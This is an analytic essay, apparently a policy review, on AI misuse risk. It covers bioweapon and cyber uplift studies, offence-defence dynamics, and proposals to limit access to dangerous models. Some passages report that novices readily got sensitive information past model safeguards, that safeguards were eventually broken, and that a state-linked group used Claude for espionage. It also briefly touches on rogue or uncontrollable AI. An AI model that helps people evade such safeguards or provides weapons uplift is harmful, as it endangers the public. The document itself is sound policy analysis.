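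Hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle to assembling the DNA than the original analysis suggested. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. The analysis counted 56 of the people with AI as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them produced the right DNA. But according to the notebooks, many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

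Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. Sixty people with AI got as far as requesting materials. If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

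It would therefore be a mistake to cite the trial as evidence that current models don't help novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. But better advice doesn't prove that novices can now do the work. Only another laboratory trial could show that, and Reflection says it is in the early stages of such trials with more capable models. The original trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

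### Biology on a computer

AI helps novices much more when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems relevant to weapons. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

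*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, which fits the contrast with the laboratory trial. But AI may be starting to help more with physical work too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts at tasks that combine biology and programming, and that one model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Robots could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, although an attacker would first need access to one.

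Other tests suggest that AI is still unreliable when an experiment doesn't go to plan. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. An AI agent saw the results up to each decision and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 per cent of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The test was small, each agent attempted each task once, and the tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, not weapons work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that many existing tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than those scientists see every day.

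A high score can also mislead because an attack takes many steps. If a plan has 30 steps, each has a 95 per cent chance of success, and failed steps can't be repeated, the whole plan works only about 21 per cent of the time. So a model could do very well on separate questions and still fail at the whole job. But at 99 per cent per step, the plan would work about 74 per cent of the time, so a small improvement on a test can go with a large increase in danger.

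### Why developers were more worried than the trial suggests

Anthropic had already reached a more worrying conclusion than the laboratory trial seems to support. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 its measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. By January 2026 he believed models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

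These judgements are consistent with the trial. A doubling is well within its confidence interval, so Hong and colleagues could easily have missed one. The studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic found notable uplift in trials on how to acquire a biological weapon. Somebody could write a much better plan with AI but still contaminate the cells. Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes only eight to ten, so estimates of a doubling or tripling are uncertain too.

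Anthropic, like any developer, had to choose safeguards before releasing its model. A finding of no significant effect means that the evidence for an effect is weak, but a reasonable chance of serious danger may still be enough to justify safeguards.

Weak evidence can make a model look safe as well as dangerous. Reflection tested how well novices could plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from Beam or Kimi K3, and concluded that neither model helps materially. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because the sample was small, one result was very different from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

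### Cyberattacks that have already happened

Attackers have already used AI for hacking on a large scale. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Amodei expects AI to become the main way people carry out cyberattacks.

This case is good evidence that AI can do useful work in a real attack, but weaker evidence that it gives novices the skills of an expert. A government can hire skilled hackers, so AI may mainly have saved this group labour. Anthropic could notice the campaign because the hackers used a hosted model rather than a downloaded one, so the number of known cases is a poor estimate of how many attacks involve AI.

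AISI gets more systematic evidence from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. They test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, not just answer questions about one. The results are also closer to reality than those of biology tests, because hacking doesn't require manual lab skills or a supply of cells.

They still differ from attacks on real networks, where staff may notice a failed attempt and block the next one. But attempts can be cheap, and AISI's attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, if only one attempt in 20 succeeded (an invented figure), an attacker would spend an average of $920 per successful intrusion. The same success rate would be a much bigger obstacle in a laboratory, where one attempt can take weeks.

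Models have improved since the espionage campaign, and people can now download ones with strong hacking abilities. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio warned that computer defences are designed for attacks that use a single piece of code carefully written by a human. He doubted that they would cope with a vast variety of programs launched at once. Amodei is less worried about hacking than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

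### Whether well-meaning people will have better AI

LeCun thinks defenders will generally keep up. In an interview before the Munk Debate, he told Griffiths (2023) that people have worried about the misuse of technology since our ancestors first picked up a bone as a weapon, and that societies have always had countermeasures. He said that if bad actors get powerful AI, the good people will have more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. His example was social media, where companies use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

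LeCun is right that defenders usually have more money and greater numbers. The most capable models have mostly come from large companies, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders before attackers had anything similar. But social media is an example where defenders can recover from mistakes. If a filter misses a post, some people see something unpleasant and a moderator can still take it down, whereas a defence against a plague might have to work the first time.

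Bengio agrees that AI could help defenders, for instance by detecting pathogens, protecting computers and tracking fraud. But he says that to defend against misused or rogue AI, we probably need safe AI first, and far more research into how to build it. Even then, he wouldn't rely on this defence alone.

LeCun's argument fails if nobody knows how to build a safe AI that is powerful enough. Suppose a company can make an extremely capable system but can't ensure that it does what its users want. Someone who wants mass death might use it anyway, but a health agency could not safely put it in charge of protecting the public. Well-meaning people might have far more money and computers than the attacker and still have no AI they could safely use for defense.

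This problem mostly concerns very powerful systems that act on their own. Programmers already use less capable AI to find flaws in software, and Bengio says that the specialised systems of 2023 were safe and could be very useful. His reply therefore casts doubt on LeCun's confidence that defenders will still be ahead when attackers have superhuman AI, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI can help defenders today.

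Bengio also worries about how fast AI could improve. He imagines someone discovering a better algorithm, running it on the large computers that companies already have, and getting a system much more intelligent than any other. The people in charge of it would be holding something like dynamite. He writes that society has a chance to adapt if AI improves slowly, but that the danger of mishaps is much greater if it improves too quickly.

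Whether a sudden jump in AI capabilities would help attackers depends on who makes it. A large company is more likely than a terrorist to make it first, and could use its lead to help defenders. The lead would be of little use if the company acted recklessly, someone stole the model, or others repeated the discovery before the defences were ready.

Bengio's original argument about rogue AI, from May 2023, shows that somebody might build a system intent on destruction, but it leaves out the AI that defenders would have. Police, companies and governments would also have very capable AI, and the system would have to defeat all of them to cause a catastrophe. Bengio's poll in the FAQ covers only whether we could protect ourselves with existing defences, not with the AI that defenders might have by then.

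The objection is fair, but having better AI doesn't guarantee a defence. Designing a plague may take much less ability than stopping one, so attackers could act before anyone had an AI good enough to protect the public, even if defenders always had the better system. Responsible organisations might also consider the most powerful AI too unsafe to build or use, while an attacker wouldn't have to be so careful.

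LeCun's argument compares the two sides' AI at a single moment. The more useful question is whether defences will be in place by the time attackers have a capable enough AI. Suppose attackers get a model with a dangerous ability L months after a closed model gains it, and defenders take T months after the closed model gains it to develop and install a defence. If T is greater than L, the public is exposed for T − L months.

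Suppose defenders have a four-month lead over attackers. A software company that can fix a flaw everywhere in one month would finish three months before attackers catch up. If defenders need a year to develop and distribute a vaccine, the public would be exposed for eight months. Doubling the lead would still leave four months of exposure. These durations are only examples.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

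The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several things, including the incentive to attack, the amount of damage and the effort each side needs. A technology could make attacks easier but less damaging, so simply saying that it favours offence may be misleading. The paper argues that finding ways to help defenders matters more than the label.

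According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that when both sides in cybersecurity invest more, attackers tend to benefit if overall investment is low, and defenders if it is high.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, q, of finding any one of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers can still use is 100 × q × (1 − q).

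| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Average number of flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

At first, better tools help attackers, because each side finds many flaws that the other misses. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because they have already fixed most of what attackers find. If AI gives both sides better tools, attackers could therefore gain for a few years before defenders do. Defenders also have to be extremely thorough, because even if they find 99 per cent of flaws, attackers would still have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one they can use.

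The example assumes that everyone installs the fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly argues that the original finding matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that never updates its computers remains exposed to flaws that programmers have already fixed. It may be in more danger once a fix is published, because the fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

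Spreading knowledge about software flaws can still be worth the risk. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers can fix the ones they learn about. An army has less reason to publish the locations of its landmines, since it would learn little from outsiders.

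Pilz and colleagues report that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between fields, with high investment helping defenders in some but not all, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Biology may be another example, because even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic substance that someone designed with a weaker AI. Pilz and colleagues add that the defenders' lead may disappear once a technology is close to the best it can be, because attackers will eventually reach the same level.

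The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI built for defence can help attackers. For example, hackers can use the same programs that software companies use to find flaws.

### Defences against a biological attack

A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers in a day. Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer, because health workers have to detect the disease, scientists have to develop a vaccine or treatment, and millions of people have to receive it. Amodei calls this an asymmetry between attack and defence, since the germ spreads by itself. He expects that unless the response is extremely fast, much of the damage will already be done, so he puts more hope in prevention.

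One way to prevent an attack is to make dangerous DNA harder to buy. Many companies make DNA to order, and they can check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the US government did not require such checks. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Bengio had suggested in 2023 that only registered, trusted people be allowed to order such products.

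Screening works whether or not the buyer has used AI, and it restricts access to a material that a chatbot's advice can't replace. But an attacker needs only one supplier to miss a dangerous order. Suppose all 38 companies screened their orders and each caught 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. Someone who tried every company would still have about a 32 per cent chance of success if the companies' mistakes were independent. Suppliers could reduce this chance considerably by warning one another, or the police, after the first refusal.

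Screening may also have to change as AI gets better at designing organisms. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses attack bacteria, not people, and similar ones might help treat infections. But a check that only compares DNA orders with known pathogens could miss a dangerous organism with a new design.

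Early detection is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If the number of infected people doubled every four days, a monitoring system that raised the alarm 20 days sooner would catch the outbreak at one thirty-second the size. Health workers could then trace far more of the infections, although they would still need tests, protective equipment and treatments that worked. Amodei also proposes research into air purification, which could slow the spread of a germ before anyone had identified it.

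RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI. It recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. If three layers each stopped 90 per cent of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. In practice the protection would be weaker, because an attacker clever enough to defeat one layer is more likely than others to defeat the next.

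Defenders also need time with new models before attackers have them. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines and vaccines with AI and to prevent the use of AI for weapons. According to Hindustan Times, the government will give the lab £100 million, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, and Google DeepMind plans to offer the lab trusted access to its leading models. Early access could help scientists start work on a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

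## How societies could stop any one person from using AGI for harm

Since defences may not be ready in time, many people who accept Bengio's argument also want to keep the most dangerous AI away from anyone who would misuse it. A rule that achieves this has to bind every person in every country for as long as anyone has the recipe or the weights. If each of roughly 195 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of enforcing the rule properly in a given year, the chance that all of them would succeed that year would be about 14 per cent. Societies can tolerate much less reliable enforcement against burglary, because a government's failure to stop burglars mainly harms its own residents.

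Almost everyone affected by restrictions on access is harmless, and many have good uses for the technology. Bengio wrote in his 2023 FAQ that superhuman AI should not be open to everyone, just as nuclear technology, guns and planes are not. But he would restrict access to a system only if nobody had shown it to be safe. That is hard to show for misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its users ask is safe in one sense but very dangerous in the hands of a murderer. The developer would have to show that the model refuses harmful requests and that nobody can remove the refusals.

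The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the least restrictive to the most.

| Measure | Who must comply | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and identity checks | Companies that host models, and their customers | Company logs, or an investigation after an attack |
| Staged release | The developer and the organisations it trusts | Unusual use, or a copy that turns up elsewhere |
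| Limits on open weights | Anyone who holds the weights | Immediately, but too late to undo it |
| Licensing, testing and liability | Developers of powerful models | Inspections, test results, whistleblowers, lawsuits |
| Control of chips | Chip makers, sellers and data-centre owners | Missing chips, power use, satellite images |
| Secrecy about methods | Researchers and other staff | Often only when a rival suddenly improves |
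| A treaty that restricts research | Governments, and through them every developer and AI researcher | Inspections, spying, interviews, whistleblowers |

### Watching the people who use hosted models

A company that hosts a model can already refuse requests and ban users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes adding "know your customer" checks. A virologist could use a model's full abilities after proving who she is and why she needs them, while a new anonymous account would get a restricted version. A banned user who opened a new account would have to pass another identity check.

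They also recommend filters on requests and answers, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. They report that some systems protected this way withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. These protections would discourage a casual attacker, but a method that works can spread to many people before the company blocks it.

Bengio has suggested in-person registration for any internet account that lets its user act online. His main purpose was to protect democracy from machines that pose as people, but registration would also help police trace an attacker. It would hurt people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and whistleblowers.

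Monitoring can also flag far more harmless people than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning mass murder. Monitoring that catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about a million harmless people. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave 98 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. A company could accept that many false alarms if it only asked the flagged users a few questions or restricted their accounts, but a police force could not acceptably arrest everyone on the list.

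All of this fails if the attacker can download an equally dangerous model.

### Staged release

A developer can also give a new model to a small group first, and to the public later or never. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving trusted defenders a head start of less than six months before similar models arrived. Anthropic had no control over its competitors' models.

Restricting access can greatly reduce the risk while it lasts. Suppose a developer gives a model to 200 organisations, each with 50 employees who can use it, so that 10,000 people have access instead of a million. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attacking, the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

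But the developer decides whom to trust, and it can be wrong. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher linked to the 2001 anthrax attacks, was the kind of person who would get early access to a model with detailed information about germs. The developer may also choose obvious partners, such as large software companies, and leave out others who need protection, such as a small hospital with old computers.

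### The dispute over open weights

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement that nobody will release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They think a public release could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to create biological weapons. They compare a release to publishing a cookbook for such weapons, which people could use indefinitely.

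Since nobody can recall published weights, the agreement would work only if someone tested every strong model before its release. The testers would also have to allow for later improvements, because somebody could download a model just under the limit and train it further on virology. At present the agreement would mainly affect Chinese companies, because they publish the strongest open models.

In his 2024 essay in favour of open models, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness prevents a few companies from controlling the technology and lets outsiders find and fix problems. He also thought closing models would not protect them from hostile governments, which are good at stealing and could carry the weights away on a thumb drive. He expected large institutions to keep individuals and other smaller bad actors in check by using AI at scale. Meta had a commercial interest in this position,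 but his arguments don't depend on it.

The point about theft is strong when the thief is a government. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that no company can realistically protect its weights from a superpower, and they recommend security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. But publishing a model, unlike theft by a government, puts it in the hands of a lone murderer. Zuckerberg's reply about individuals resembles LeCun's view that the good people will have better AI, and it has the same weakness in biology. Outsiders could do some of their checking through supervised access to closed models. The argument about power is harder to answer, because every restriction leaves the technology with whoever is exempt.

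Bengio quotes his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, who asked, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" The comparison is unfair to existing open models because, unlike nuclear weapons, millions of people use them for ordinary work. Bengio himself is more moderate. He wants scientists to keep sharing results and code wherever this doesn't endanger the public, and he would speed up work on specialised systems, which he considers much safer. He would withhold only the code and parameters of large general-purpose systems that people could turn into weapons.

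His opponents can accept this in principle and still disagree about which models to restrict. They can also point out that restrictions make it harder for independent researchers to check whether a company chose those models to suit its own interests.

### Licences, tests and lawsuits

A government could require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model. Bengio includes licensing, audits and tests of dangerous abilities among the policies governments can adopt without knowing exactly what a superhuman AI will look like. Hendrycks and colleagues favour compulsory government tests but not licences. They argue that the best safeguards change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to identify them. Governments have to be involved in the testing because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret.

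They would presume that developers are partly responsible when somebody uses their AI to cause great harm, rather than require licences. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to keep improving its safeguards without being told to by a regulator. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) suggests a related AI danger tax and would also charge companies for harm done with open models they release.

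Both ideas work better against fraud and ordinary hacking than against catastrophes. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a plague that killed ten million people would create damages of $100 trillion. A company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so beyond a certain point extra deaths would cost it nothing. Nielsen also expects some open models to come from groups with little or no money, perhaps anonymous ones, that nobody could usefully sue or tax.

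Existing laws mostly regulate what developers do and report, not who may have a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. A developer can comply with these laws and still publish dangerous weights, though it would be embarrassing to contradict its own safety plan.

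The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. By default, this covers any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, even if its weights are open. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which can limit access to a hosted model but not to copies that people have already downloaded.

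### Tracking chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use cameras that reveal tampering to check that the chips were still there. Officials would also have to confirm that chips owners call obsolete are destroyed, so that nobody secretly resells them.

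The chips could help with enforcement. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals to several known places. This is precise enough to identify the country but not the building, and the chip could shut itself down in a country where it isn't allowed. Chips might also need regular permission to keep running, or connect only to other approved chips, so that nobody could combine smuggled ones into a large cluster. Much of this needs only new firmware, the basic software inside the chip. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

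The main advantage of these controls is that few people have to comply, because most users never buy an advanced chip. The burden falls on data-centre owners, who would face inspections, and on buyers in countries that the United States or its allies distrust. A permission system would also give whoever runs it the power to switch off other people's computers, and hackers would have a strong reason to attack it.

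Chip controls are much better at stopping an unauthorised developer than an unauthorised user. A user can run published weights on rented machines, so cloud companies would also have to check their customers.

### Keeping methods secret

In the FAQ, Bengio proposes that developers of dangerous general-purpose systems also withhold some of the engineering tricks that make those systems work. He accepts that this would slow the research that defenders need, but he expects a rogue organisation to progress even more slowly, since it would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists.

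Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such secrets get out. A researcher at an American company might visit family in a rival country, where officials won't let them leave until they talk. Some employees may publish a model's weights because they believe everyone should have the technology, or because they think AI itself should be set free. Companies could limit access to the people who need it, vet new staff more thoroughly and warn one another about employees dismissed as security risks.

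These measures could harm employees and science. Sharing the names of dismissed staff could end an innocent person's career or punish a whistleblower. Excluding foreigners would be worse. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad. Secrecy can also fail without warning, because inspectors can't count the people who know how to train a model the way they count chips, and another team may discover the same method independently.

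### A treaty that also stops research

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to destroy humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They mainly fear misaligned AI, but they say a halt would also reduce misuse.

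The draft sets limits on the number of calculations that go into training a model:

- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the rules they propose would bar its developer from training it again. People could keep using the AI they already have.

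To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and move every large cluster into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, no one could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would do 10^22 calculations in about two weeks but would need about four years to do 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore train a modest model, but not one near the frontier.

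This protection weakens if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years, an ability that once took 10^24 calculations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which the same private cluster could complete in about two and a half weeks. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

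For that reason they would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance through interviews, spying and whistleblower protections. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban would be hard to limit to dangerous work, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. A researcher could also break the ban with just a notebook and a small computer.

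The draft does less about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues say that if running a model is dangerous in itself, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which is more intrusive. They want development to stop before anyone trains such a model. The cap on private clusters would help a little, because Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3 lists at least 64 chips. But people could still run strong models that fit on a single server, and nobody can delete every copy of them.

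Nearly every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rule elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues propose pressuring countries that refuse, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a forbidden project.

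Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want hacking and other dangerous abilities, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The inspections in the MIRI draft would ease that suspicion, but they wouldn't remove the military's reasons for wanting the technology. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

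The talks between the United States and China are at an early stage at most. The White House announced in September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither measure limits who can obtain a dangerous system. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

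The two countries are more likely to agree on stopping terrorists than on their own AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country would gain if they went missing. A narrow deal on chips or on open models with dangerous biological capabilities would similarly serve both governments, without requiring either to give up its most capable AI.

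### Bostrom's policing and Bengio's objection

None of these measures would be enough in Bostrom's imagined "easy nukes" world, where anyone can build a bomb from common materials. He argues that only two things would reliably protect such a world: policing so effective that almost nobody could prepare an act of mass destruction without the authorities stepping in, and global governance strong enough to make every country maintain such policing.

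Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody wears around the neck. AI reviews the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can call the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He supposes that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier monitoring example, two very accurate checks still left about a hundred harmless people on the list for every attacker.

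Citing Bostrom's paper, Bengio writes that some people see the risk as a reason to consider a global dictatorship that watches every citizen second by second. That overstates Bostrom's position. Bostrom says that extreme surveillance and global governance could also entrench a tyranny, and he doesn't judge whether they would be worth it overall. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that critics often misread him. Bostrom says surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some technology could kill billions, but he doesn't claim that such a technology exists.

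Bengio's main objection is that the surveillance wouldn't work. A government that controlled a central AI and all political power would probably focus on keeping that power, as authoritarian governments have done before. In the FAQ he adds that these governments lack the checks that correct false beliefs, such as the belief that the ruling clique would be safe from an AI accident.

This is a good reason to expect a surveillance state to be reckless with its own AI, but a weaker reason to expect the state to ignore a lone murderer, because a plague could kill the dictator too. Such a state might well stop more individual attackers than a democracy does, while making permanent tyranny and loss of control over AI more likely. Bostrom's plan could therefore prevent the attacks it is meant to prevent and still leave people worse off.

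Nielsen points out that safe AI doesn't help if bad people build an unsafe one. He suggests working on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, not a mathematical proof. He thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives.

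Nielsen is encouraged that Apple, Google and even America's National Security Agency seem to have done individuals little harm, considering how much they know. But Apple can't imprison anyone, and its customers can buy another phone, so its restraint is poor evidence of how a monopoly with police powers would behave. Nielsen has no design yet, and he also says people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like Bostrom's. According to a summary of *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson likewise warned against relying too much on governance.

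Bengio prefers monitoring dangerous activities to monitoring everyone. He notes in the FAQ that democracies already regulate weapons, monitor large flows of money and restrict human cloning without becoming police states. For AI, this would mean monitoring data centres, chip sales and orders for dangerous DNA. The approach works as long as an attacker needs something that is being monitored. It would fail in a world of easy nukes, where the materials for a bomb are things everyone has, such as glass and batteries.

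He would also try to reduce the number of people who want to commit mass murder by giving everyone enough food, health care, education and mental health treatment. These are good aims anyway, but they would take a long time and couldn't solve the problem alone. If they halved each holder's yearly chance of attacking from one in a million to one in two million, the yearly risk that at least one of a million holders attacks would fall only from 63 to 39 per cent.

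### International laboratories and inspectors

In the FAQ, Bengio proposed giving the most powerful AI to neutral international organisations that combine features of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, and CERN is a physics laboratory that many governments fund and run together. The new organisations would develop safe AI systems that help everyone, including systems that could defend against a rogue AI. Governments would watch for secret projects elsewhere and punish countries that started them.

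He also described how such a laboratory might handle a new system much more intelligent than any before it. A committee trained in strict procedures, not one person, would decide what to ask it in the first tests.

By 2024 he favoured a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, each controlled by several governments. He worried that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could use it to stop everyone else from building one, and a network would spread that power. He thought governments were unlikely to nationalise the AI companies outright. Another possibility was a partnership in which governments would secure the most advanced models and companies would sell safe products based on them.

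A network of laboratories protects better against a takeover than a single laboratory does, but it is more likely to have a leak. If each laboratory had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its weights to someone who publishes them, the chance of at least one leak over 20 years would be 18 per cent with one laboratory and 87 per cent with ten. So the network Bengio prefers for preventing a dictatorship could make it easier for a lone murderer to get a copy, unless the laboratories are extremely secure or don't all hold the most dangerous systems.

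The proposal also depends on companies and governments giving up something they value. Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national race for superintelligence. They warn that a purely national project would invite sabotage from rivals afraid of what it might do. Members of an international project would have less reason to attack it, but a country left out would have the same fears.

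### The people and countries left out

Every restriction on misuse gives more power to whoever keeps access. Transformer reported in 2026 that Bengio thinks this problem gets too little attention. His examples were companies that use AI to preserve a monopoly and politicians who use it against their opponents. Nielsen is uneasy about a broader shift of power towards people who understand technology, because most proposed remedies for dangerous technology involve building more technology.

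Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, since it would centralise computing and track researchers. To limit this risk, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. They also argue that without the treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. That argument is convincing for people who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see the treaty's inspectors as the more immediate threat.

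Countries would not be equal under such a treaty either. The draft starts with a council of just the United States and China, because decisions are easier with fewer members and those two have the most advanced AI. Other powerful countries might join the council later. The rest would get access to AI for permitted uses, and might face sanctions if they refused to sign.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers, and the other members promise not to build the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all are thought to have nuclear weapons. Governments may find a bargain over AI harder to accept, because AI could transform medicine and industry, which makes it harder to do without than the bomb. Bengio proposes sharing AI's profits among all people and involving a broad range of them in decisions about it. This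 could make an AI treaty fairer, but agreement will probably take longer if more governments have to sign, and open models keep improving in the meantime.

Bostrom argues that if one malicious person could kill billions, the world could not tolerate even one country, however small, whose government refused to police its citizens closely enough. That would include a well-run democracy that refused because its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to everyone else would be far greater.

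## Comparing misuse with loss of control

Rules against misuse have to work on people who want to break them. Most people in a position to cause a loss of control would rather avoid one, because a company that builds an AI it can't stop endangers itself too. This difference in motives is a reason to expect loss of control to be easier to handle, but good intentions don't help much while nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably do what its developers intend.

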